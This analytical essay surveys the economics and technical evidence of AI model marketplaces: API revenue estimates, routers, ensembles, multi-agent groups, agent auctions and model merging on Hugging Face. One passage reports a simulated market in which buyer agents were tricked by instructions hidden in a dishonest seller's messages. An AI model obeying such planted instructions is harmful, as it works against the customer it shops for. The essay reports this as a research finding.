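Estimates of total sales vary widely. Nagle and Yue put the 2025 API market at $35 billion, $43 billion or $60 billion, depending on the method. The lowest figure is extrapolated from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues cite Menlo's estimate that companies' spending on APIs had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. If that was a yearly rate, even $35 billion is probably much too high.

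In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated total AI revenue at $110 billion over the previous twelve months, and at an annual rate of $175 billion in June 2026. These figures cover much more than API sales, since they include consumer products and the laboratories' own spending on cloud computing for training. When a customer pays OpenAI and OpenAI then pays a cloud company, the same dollar can count twice. The $175 billion figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is less reliable if June was not a typical month.

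APIs may provide a fairly small part of an AI laboratory's revenue. Nagle and Yue used estimates that OpenAI's total revenue was running at $12 billion a year in July 2025 and that about 20% of it came from its API. On those figures, a 10% rise in API sales would have raised OpenAI's total revenue by only 2%.

Sales don't directly limit spending on training, because investors cover the shortfall. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the consultancy Fideres, says that no developer of large language models is yet profitable on its own. It cites reports that Anthropic expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, and says that Amazon has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in the company. Extra revenue might therefore just let a laboratory borrow less. But it might also raise training spending by more than its own amount, if rising sales convince investors to pay for a bigger training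 run.

### How much sooner would the next model come?

A simple calculation shows how much time extra revenue could buy. Suppose that the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year, as in Epoch AI's estimate, and that a laboratory pays for all of it from revenue. The laboratory then gets 10% more revenue than it otherwise would have and spends all of the extra on training, without driving up the price of chips. It reaches any given amount of computing power earlier by

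time gained = ln(1.1) / ln(5) = 0.059 years, or about 22 days.

If revenue doubles, the laboratory makes a one-time gain of ln(2) / ln(5) years, or about five months. Its lead would grow by another 22 days each year only if revenue rose by a further 10% each year relative to its old path.

With the frontier rising by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 22 days amounts to less than one point. The gain also depends on each of the assumptions:

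| What happens to the extra 10% of revenue | Time gained |
|---|---|
| All of it buys computing power for training | 22 days |
| Half of it pays for running models for the new customers | 11 days |
| All of it buys training, but investors already pay half of the training bill and add nothing | 11 days |
| All of it buys training, and investors match every extra dollar | 41 days |
| All of it buys training, while better methods also triple the value of each unit of computing power every year | 13 days |

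The last row gives a smaller gain because a laboratory with improving methods would soon have reached the same level anyway. The table also assumes that more computing power reliably produces a better model, and that the laboratory can get the chips. If every laboratory has more money but chip factories are at full capacity, much of the money will only raise the price of chips.

### How much of the money does an independent marketplace add?

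Nagle and Yue estimate that spending through OpenRouter was about $182 million in 2025. This was 0.5% of their $35 billion estimate for the whole market, or about 2% if the market was only $8.4 billion. Even if all of this had been new money for the laboratories and they had spent it all on training, the same formula gives a gain of one to five days.

OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then. The research firm Sacra estimated OpenRouter's own revenue at $140 million a year in July 2026, as Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee, customers were spending around $2.5 billion a year through the platform. That is about 1.5% of Azhar's figure for total AI revenue, which would correspond to roughly three days. The estimate is hard to check, and the figures reported with it seem inconsistent. Asplund says the number of tokens nearly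 tripled while revenue per token fell by about 60%, which would raise revenue by only a fifth, but growth of 29% a month would nearly triple revenue in four months. The figures may cover different periods.

Much of the spending through an aggregator also replaces direct sales. If a company that used to buy Claude from Anthropic starts to buy it through OpenRouter, Anthropic earns roughly the same and OpenRouter gets a fee. If the company switches to Google's model, the revenue moves from Anthropic to Google. The laboratories' combined revenue rises only when customers spend more on their models than they otherwise would have, and it falls when customers switch to cheap open models.

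Suppose OpenRouter brings a laboratory ten new customers who each spend $1,000, while nine existing customers who had each spent the same amount discover open models there and leave. If those nine now pay an inference provider about $125 each for the same work, OpenRouter handles more than $11,000 of sales, but the laboratory's revenue rises by only $1,000.

Some releases appear to bring in new use. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, Fradkin saw no matching drop in the use of comparable models on OpenRouter. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released later that month, mostly replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these comparisons assume that the releases did not draw people to OpenRouter from other services. Some of Gemini's apparently new users could already have been Google's direct customers.

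The laboratories are best placed to check whether their direct sales fall when customers start using an aggregator. A laboratory that found it was losing more revenue than it gained could stop selling through the aggregator, as long as its customers wanted the model enough to go back to buying it directly.

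## Can several models together do what the best one cannot?

Selling access to models might fund the development of better ones sooner. A marketplace could also help more directly if models from different sellers could together do what the best of them cannot do alone. Developers combine finished models in three main ways. A router sends each request to one model. An ensemble puts the same request to several models and combines their answers. A multi-agent system divides a task and gives the parts to different agents. All three leave the models' weights unchanged, whereas merging produces a new model.

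A combination can look better than the best single model just because it uses more computation. With the same amount, the single model could reason for longer or make several attempts.

### Sending each request to one model

Suppose the online shop sends its emails to a router instead of a named model. The router converts each email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with past requests for which it has every model's result. From these it estimates each model's chance of answering the email well and uses that as the model's score, from which it can deduct something for price. It sends the email to the model with the highest score. In the simplest version, the router finds the most similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them.

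A router only chooses which model answers each request, so it can beat the best model only on requests where that model fails and another succeeds. Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 requests right and model B gets 80 right, including 5 of the 10 that A gets wrong. A perfect router would get 95 right. But an imperfect router may send B some of the 15 requests that only A gets right. If it sends B four of those and four of the five that only B gets right, it gets 90 right, the same as A alone.

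Saving money is easier, because the router only has to recognise requests that are easy enough for B. If B costs a tenth as much as A and the router sends B 80% of the requests, the bill falls by 72%.

Much of the early work aimed at such savings. FrugalGPT (2023) used a cascade, in which a small model tries first and larger ones take over if necessary. RouteLLM (2024) trained its router on preference data, or records of which of two answers people liked better. In later tests on newer models, FrugalGPT had trouble saving money without losing accuracy.

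### How far routers get beyond the best model

Those later tests come from *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of routers. It tested them on ten sets of difficult questions, using a pool of 13 leading models from eight providers, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate on average than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy.

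The 4% gain seems to hold at equal cost. One router, Avengers-Pro, was almost always either cheaper than any single model of similar accuracy or more accurate than any single model of similar cost. The researchers chose each router's most accurate setting after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the routers' accuracy, but they chose the best single model in the same way. The 4% is relative to GPT-5's score, so the gain is less than four percentage points.

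This is a small improvement on the best model of the time. The lead might last, because a router's owner can add GPT-5's successor to the pool as soon as it is released. But the pool would outperform the successor only if the older models could still answer some questions that the successor could not.

Companies already sell routing. OpenAI built it into GPT-5, and Hugging Face built it into its chat service, HuggingChat Omni. OpenRouter's router, which chooses among models as well as providers, was the only commercial router in the comparison. Its accuracy was 24.7% below GPT-5's, although it had far more models to choose from. OpenRouter selects those models and users cannot change them, so the selection might explain some of the shortfall.

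In a second test, Li, Zhang and colleagues used 20 small models of similar size. The average scores, which *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists in full, give a good idea of what routers have learned:

| Way of choosing the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random for each question | 48.8 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
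| A model that got the question right, whenever there was one | 91.6 |

The best router does almost as well as someone who knows which model is best at mathematics and which at programming. It does much worse than a perfect router, which would send each problem to a model that can solve it.

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods, which included simply looking up similar past requests, differed by only about 0.2 points on average. Even the best router scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect one. The researchers then used 13 times as much training data and larger networks to read the requests, and trained those networks further, which together raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

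On one benchmark with nine models, about 65% of the gap between the routers and a perfect router came from the 14% of questions that at most three models could answer. The routers mostly sent these questions to models that were good overall, but the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the nine models.

A perfect router's score can also exaggerate what a pool can do. If 20 models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 99.7% of the time, but nobody could know which. Lu and colleagues checked for this by asking each model ten times and counting it as correct only if most of its answers were. The perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so one-off luck explains little of the gap. A model that made the same lucky guess every time would still count as correct.

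The researchers suggest that routers might do better if they could use the beginning of each model's answer to choose between them. This would cost more, since several models would have to start answering every request.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that even a perfect router gained little from additional models once it had a moderate number, and that a few well-chosen models could outperform a larger random selection. A buyer with a good router may therefore need only a handful of the hundreds of models on OpenRouter.

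### Three models and a vote

Unlike a router, an ensemble can correct a model's mistakes. The simplest ensemble is a majority vote. Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three models are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

The vote is much better than any of its members but slightly worse than a single model that is right 90% of the time. If that model costs no more than the three voters together, the shop should buy it instead.

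The errors of real models are not independent. If all three models succeed or fail together in 60% of cases, the vote is no better than one model in those cases and gains only in the other 40%:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6% = 83.8%

With independent errors, adding two more voters would be enough to beat the 90% model, because five voters would be right 94.2% of the time. With the shared errors, even a thousand voters would not beat it. They would be right in nearly all of the 40% of cases where the models differ but in only 80% of the rest, so their overall accuracy would be at most 88%.

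Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. On about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

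Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models could both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. But if most of the effect is real, a buyer would gain less from combining the most accurate models, because they tend to make the same errors.

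The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. With four options, two wrong models may choose different answers while the third is right, leaving a three-way tie that a random choice resolves correctly a third of the time. In the example with independent failures, breaking ties this way would raise the vote's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7% if wrong answers were random, and to 90.9% if wrong models agreed 60% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers therefore lowers accuracy by less than a point, while failing on the same questions lowers it by several.

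Similar errors also weaken the checks a marketplace would need. Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model judge the answers of others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It overrated models from its own company even more. If a buyer hires a second AI to check the first, the second will therefore probably miss some of the same mistakes.

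### Six models, or the best one six times

A vote needs answers that match exactly, which rarely happens with emails or reports. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularised a method for longer answers. Several models each write a draft, and another model, the aggregator, reads them all and writes a final answer. The method can repeat this over several rounds.

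The ensemble, using six open-weight models and three rounds, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. WizardLM, one of its strongest members, scored 51.3% alone. The ensemble also beat GPT-4o, a leading closed model of the time. This looked like strong evidence that a group of weaker models could outperform the best single model.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ensemble needed six different models. They kept the same aggregator but had WizardLM write all six drafts, which works because a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run. In their two-round version, six different models scored 59.1% and six drafts from WizardLM scored 65.7%. The improvement over a single answer therefore did not depend on having several models, and running the best model repeatedly improved the score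 more.

Specialists would seem to have more to offer one another, so the researchers also combined a general model, a programming model and a mathematics model. They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts each and compared them with repeated drafts from whichever model was best at the subject, also using that model as the aggregator. It wrote six drafts too, except in mathematics, where the best model could take in only a short text and the researchers combined three:

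| Subject | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Best model, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Programming | 49.5% | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| Mathematics | 69.6% | 67.6% | 69.8% |

In programming and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist, because the aggregator also received drafts from models that were bad at the subject. But using a specialist requires knowing which one to choose. When the researchers combined all three subjects into one test, two of the mixtures beat repeated drafts from one model, by 0.17% and 0.35%.

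All these models predate 2025, so the scores are of historical interest, but the reason behind them may still apply. In more than 200 experiments, ensembles did better when their drafts were better or more varied, but quality had the larger effect. Today's best models may be closer in quality, which would make mixing them less harmful, but it would also help less if their errors are more alike.

### Dividing a task among agents

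A multi-agent system can divide a task among its models, whereas routers and ensembles give every model the whole task. Dividing the work might let the group finish tasks that no member could do alone, and the patchwork AGI hypothesis depends on this being possible.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first kind of group, agents work separately and the system joins their results. In the second, a lead agent assigns the work and checks it. In the third, the agents discuss the task as equals, and the fourth has both a lead agent and some discussion. Every system had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers let the single agent take more steps to make up for working alone.

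| Task | One agent | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Across all tasks and kinds of group, the average relative change was −0.3%. The two software tests used only 20 problems per system, so small differences there mean little.

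The large gain in financial analysis came from work that divides naturally. One agent could read a company's official filings while another looked at news and regulation and a third assessed the effect on operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked deeply into any of them.

Minecraft tasks do not divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job needed doing, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up effort needed for the task.

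Groups helped mainly when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time. Above that level, the overhead of coordination usually outweighed the remaining room for improvement. The exact threshold is uncertain, but the general pattern was the most reliable result in the study. It suggests that groups are most useful for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where they could make a capability available sooner. As models improve at a task, groups become less useful for it.

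The comparison may have favored the groups. The researchers report equal budgets for reasoning, but a single agent had 67.7 successes per thousand tokens in their units, while a group with a lead agent had only 21.5. The two had nearly the same overall success rate, so the group apparently used about three times as many tokens. A single agent with three times as many tokens might also have done better at financial analysis.

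Larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination, as in Becker and Murphy's model of teams. A single agent in the study took about seven turns per task, and the researchers' fitted curve implies that ten agents would take about 157. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, groups of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. In the web-development experiments in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as more joined. The best size evidently depends on the task, but neither study gives a reason to expect much from hundreds of agents.

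### Copies of one model, or models from many sellers

In the main experiments, every agent in a group ran on the same model, so a laboratory could get the gain in financial analysis with copies of its own model. The gain is good evidence that dividing the work helps, but no evidence that trade between developers does.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also tested 13 groups that mixed stronger and weaker models, some from different companies, on the web-research task. Mixed groups with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up only of the strong model. Mixed groups whose agents worked as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

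There were exceptions. Among Anthropic's models, a weak lead agent with strong agents under it scored 42%, compared with 32% for a group of only strong models. In all three companies' model families, having strong agents do the work mattered more than having a strong lead. A buyer might therefore save money by using a cheap lead agent. But these results come from a single benchmark, so they are weak evidence about mixing models in general. The researchers also did not test models trained for different specialities or agents with their own private data.

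### Agents that pay for the right to act

None of these groups used prices. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a system that did. He named it the Hayek machine after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect. Its agents were simple rules, each with a condition and an action. They bid for the right to act and paid one another, and the system removed those that lost their money. Baum tested it on simulated block-stacking puzzles.

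*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rules with agents based on language models. Each agent has a fixed bid, some money and two prompts, one describing when it should act and the other what it should do. At every step of a task, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. If the task succeeds, the last agent to act receives the reward.

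Suppose a planner bids 5, an executor 8 and a verifier 9, and a solved problem earns 12. The planner pays 5 to the system and receives 8 from the executor, for a profit of 3. The executor pays 8 and receives 9 from the verifier. The verifier pays 9 and receives the reward of 12. All three therefore share in the reward, although only the verifier receives it directly. If the solution is wrong, the verifier loses 9, while the other two still make a profit. A verifier that keeps accepting bad work goes bankrupt, and without its payments the executor starts losing money too.

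Between tasks, agents pay rent. The system removes those that run out of money and replaces them, often with corrected versions of their prompts. It also makes altered copies of the richest agents. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest-bidding rival so that it wins its first auction, and its bid never changes. The researchers tried more flexible bids, but fixed ones worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles.

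Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the bids of the surviving agents approach the value of acting in each situation. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and newcomers outbid those that bid too little. The proof requires situations to recur with stable rewards, which an open market with new models every month would not provide. Bankruptcy also does not remove a group of colluding agents if the group makes an overall profit.

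### Did prices cause the gains?

The researchers deliberately gave most agents less than they needed for the whole task. On a set of competition mathematics problems, each agent could write only a short passage. A population based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 15.9% of the problems before training and 57.0% afterwards. The same model working alone without the length limit solved 51.9%.

However, 57.0% was the score of the best run. The average was 43.9%, well below the single agent's score. The market made up for much of the handicap the researchers had imposed, but it did not reliably outperform the ordinary model.

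The results for financial research are more favourable. A trained population of agents, each limited to one of four tools, answered 60% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four. But the test had only 20 questions, so that is 12 correct answers against 9. The population also beat a single agent based on the same model at designing how a chip should carry out its calculations, by about 9% on a combined measure of energy and time.

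Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered for financial research:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without copies of the richest agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacements for failed agents | 26.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about one question in 20. Removing either way of creating new agents lowered it far more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts and keeping the good ones. But the largest drop could also have occurred because the only agent with a search tool went bankrupt and nobody replaced it, leaving the rest unable to search.

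Prices could still have contributed through selection, since the system copies or removes agents based on their wealth. To isolate this effect, one would run the same system with the same number of tokens but select agents by how often their tasks succeeded. None of the versions in the table does this. The nearest comparison is GEA, in which agents share experience and evolve without a market. GEA scored 50% and the market scored 60%, a difference of two questions, but GEA's agents also had access to every tool, unlike the market's.

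Extra computation is an equally plausible explanation. The market trained on 30 tasks before the test, while the ordinary single agent had no such training. The auctions also need computation, because every agent must run the model to decide whether to bid. With ten agents and six steps, that makes 60 bidding decisions on top of the six actions.

The best evidence that the market's gains come from more than extra computation is a programming task called Cloudcast, in which the goal was to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud services. In 30 rounds, the market reached a cost of 673 on average and 657 at best. A group of agents that made 30 separate attempts, without learning from one to the next, got no lower than 999. OpenEvolve, a method that improves a program over many generations without a market, reached 930 after 300 rounds. The result from the separate attempts shows that learning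 between rounds helped. The OpenEvolve result is some evidence that the market's way of learning was better, but rounds of the two methods can involve very different amounts of work, and the study does not compare them at an equal number of tokens.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a generalist would take over the financial market. They added an agent that had all the tools. It multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single copy while the specialists spread. The generalist's prompt had filled with broad instructions for many situations, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise. But all the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the result concerns the division of instructions and tools. It doesn't show that a narrow model can compete with a more capable general one.

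### Buying from other people's agents

All the agents in *Economy of Minds* work for the same owner, and their success is measured by a test score. In an open market, a buyer's agent has to choose between sellers who want its money, usually before it can judge their work.

Microsoft researchers studied this situation in Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The best models made nearly ideal purchases when the search tool presented the right sellers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Some models could also be tricked, for instance by instructions hidden in a dishonest seller's messages.

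Better models may compare offers more carefully, and a marketplace could hold back all offers until a deadline so that speed no longer mattered. Without such a rule, a developer who sold to these agents would earn more by answering faster than by building a more capable model.

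## Do shared models get better as people build on them?

On a repository such as Hugging Face, people can build on one another's models instead of only combining the models' answers. If each developer kept the previous gains and added another, a shared model might eventually surpass the laboratories' best models. For that to happen, the changes would have to add ability, and people would have to find the good versions and build on them.

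### Four ways to make a derivative model

The online shop could fine-tune a model on 5,000 old emails and its staff's replies, repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the model's replies closer to the staff's. This can add ability if the examples contain something the model could not do before. It can also damage other abilities that depend on the same weights. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) saw both effects when they fine-tuned a mathematics model on about 1,000 problems in Japanese. Its accuracy on new problems of this kind rose from 18.4% to 33.6%, but its average score on general Japanese tests fell from 60.1 to 43.4.

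With an adapter, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. In LoRA, a common method, a large table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter can also add ability, and having less room to change the model can be an advantage. The same mathematics model reached 43.2% with an adapter and kept a general Japanese score of 55.9.

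Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Its main form is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops. Rounding the weights adds no new abilities and may make the model slightly worse.

Merging involves no further training. It can bring abilities from different models together, but it adds no new examples to learn from.

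### Why a merge usually needs a common ancestor

The simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of weights in the two models, and λ is the first model's share of the mixture, between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.60 in the first model and 0.44 in the second, an equal mixture makes it 0.52.

Task arithmetic, a variant of averaging, starts from the base model that both models came from. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, and fine-tuning raised it by 0.10 in one model and lowered it by 0.06 in the other, task arithmetic adds both changes to the base and gets 0.54. Averaging keeps only half of each change and gets 0.52. With either method, changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Another method, TIES, tries to prevent this by discarding small changes and keeping only those in the prevailing direction for each weight.

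Averaging usually fails for models trained separately from scratch, because the units in a neural network have no fixed order. One model might use its first unit to detect plurals and its second to detect the past tense, while another does the reverse. In their average, each unit partly detects both and detects neither well. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its order, so the average combines units that do the same job.

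Developers can get around this by matching up the models' units first, or by stacking whole layers from different models, which they call Frankenmerging. Stacking takes a lot of trial and error. An unoptimised stack that Akiba and colleagues tried solved none of the Japanese mathematics problems. Developers therefore mostly merge related models.

### Families with many children and few grandchildren

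Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped which models were built from which others among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers there can tag a model with the one they started from and whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, merged it or gave it an adapter. The researchers used these tags to draw family trees, which leave out any relationship that a developer did not record.

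The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's original, 13 of them compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, were built on further, and the tree ends after five generations.

The longest lines of descent among models on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations, but lines that long are unusual. Laufer and colleagues counted about 191,000 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent model. Of these, about 41,000 also had a recorded grandparent and 11,000 a great-grandparent.

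To see how traits pass from one model to the next, the researchers compared the models' listed licences, languages, tasks and other tags. Related models had more in common than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like their parent, which suggests that developers tend to make the same kinds of changes. About 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, and some of these changes may have broken the original terms. Derivatives also listed fewer languages, often only English.

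This is some evidence that people mostly adapt models to narrower uses. It is indirect, because the researchers compared the models' descriptions and did not test what the models could do. For example, a derivative whose description lists only English might still write good French.

The documentation also gets worse. A derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and software wrote at least part of it for about 30% of derivatives. People looking for a good model to build on therefore have less information with each generation.

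### What people download

Most of these models have few users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to records outsiders cannot see. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Of the remaining 851,000 models, 2,875 received about half of all downloads.

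Before late 2022, American developers had over 60% of downloads. Among models released in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Most of the rest went to models from international online groups and from individuals, whose countries the researchers did not record. Downloads became less concentrated for several years, then more concentrated again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models gained users.

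The models' training data has also become less open. In 2022, 79% of downloads were of models with public training data, but by 2025 the share was below 40%. Without the data, people can still alter a model, but they can't correct the data and retrain the model. The lack of data also makes merging hard to evaluate. Akiba and colleagues could not compare their merged model with one trained on all the data used for the models it combined, because most of that data was secret.

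Much of the recent growth has been in making models easier to run. Quantized models' share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models' share fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, such as LM Studio's community, had over 22% of recent downloads.

Longpre and colleagues also had people check how developers had made the 2,875 most popular models. Models derived two or more times received 7% of the downloads in this group. This figure is rough, because the shares for individual methods in the second round of derivation add up to 16%, perhaps with some models counted under several methods. It also leaves out less popular models, which could have longer histories. Still, people who use popular models seem to mostly use originals and their immediate derivatives.

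Download counts don't measure capability. One of the most downloaded models of all time is BERT, a small model from 2018 that cannot hold a conversation. Some software downloads models automatically. For example, the program vLLM fetches a tiny model called OPT-125M for its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. In 2025, half of all downloads were of models with no more than about 406 million weights, far fewer than a leading language model has. An inference provider can download a large model once and serve it to a million customers, and the best closed models have no downloads.

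For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, which reduced the effect of automatic downloads. This measures popularity better, but only tests can show whether a popular model is better than an unpopular one.

### A Japanese model learns mathematics

Merging gives the clearest example of combining shared models into one that can do something none of them could do well. Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They merged three models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, one good at Japanese and two good at mathematics in English.

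A program then searched for the best mixture. It varied how strongly each model contributed and how many of its changes to keep, tested the mixture on 1,069 problems, and used the results to choose the next ones to try. After 1,000 attempts, the researchers gave the best mixture 250 new problems:

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the common ancestor | 2.0% | 55.7 |
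| Japanese model | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| Better of the two mathematics models | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Best result from fine-tuning or an adapter | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Merged model | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | not given |

An answer counted only if the result was right and the working was in Japanese. A mathematics model that reasoned correctly in English therefore failed, so part of the gain probably came from making existing mathematical skill usable in Japanese. That still helps Japanese users, and merging achieved it without the damage to general Japanese that fine-tuning caused. But the merged model did not advance the frontier, because GPT-4 was far ahead.

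When the researchers included eight irrelevant models in a similar search, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.8%. Their original result depended on people choosing three suitable models from the thousands available.

The search required no training, but testing a thousand mixtures on 1,069 problems each meant generating more than a million answers. *Model Merging* (2026) identifies repeated testing as the main computational burden of evolutionary searches like this one. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation can find comparably good mixtures with far fewer tests, especially when only the proportions vary. It uses the results so far to predict which mixture is most worth trying next.

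### Nine specialists, or twelve strangers' models

If merging three models helps, merging hundreds might help much more. Early research could not settle this. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) notes that the few studies of models with around 13 billion weights had merged only two or three at a time.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested larger groups. They trained nine specialists in fields such as algebra, chemistry and programming, starting from the same base model, and did this for bases of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They then made 10,866 merged models and measured each one's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen. The average loss followed a simple formula:

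loss = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

N is the size of the base model, k is the number of specialists in the merge, and b is a small constant. L∞(N) is the loss that remains no matter how many specialists are added, and A(N) sets how much merging can reduce the loss. If b is zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80% of the loss that merging can remove, and going from five to nine removes only another 9%. Further reductions have to come mainly from better specialists or a larger base model, and someone has to pay to train either.

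Merging came close to the results of training one model on all nine fields, with a tiny fraction of the computing. That saves money, but it does not show that a merged model can do more than an ordinarily trained one. The specialists were also trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so much of the combined knowledge came from one laboratory's system.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on models from Hugging Face, which are less orderly than these specialists. The study used four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. It merged random groups of these versions by six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat both the base model and every model in the merge,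 and its average gain was generally less than 1%.

The Japanese result was much better, probably because the three merged models had complementary skills and the program tuned the mixture for one task. Hitit and colleagues used random groups of models and fixed settings, and averaged over many tasks. Merging therefore seems to work best for someone who knows what they want and which models to combine, and a large pool makes it harder to know which models to combine.

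### Better models that few people use

The concentration of downloads could mean that users have already found the best models. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, checked this by testing over 2,000 derivatives of four base models on questions about science, language, general knowledge, programming and mathematics:

| Family | Best popular model | Average random choice | Best little-used model |
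|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 60.1% | 74.7% |

Choosing a popular model is fairly sensible. In the Llama family, the popular version ranked about 41st out of 617, so someone who picked a derivative at random would probably do worse. But some derivatives are better, and the difference can be large on a single subject. On grade-school mathematics problems, the best Llama derivative scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the popular version.

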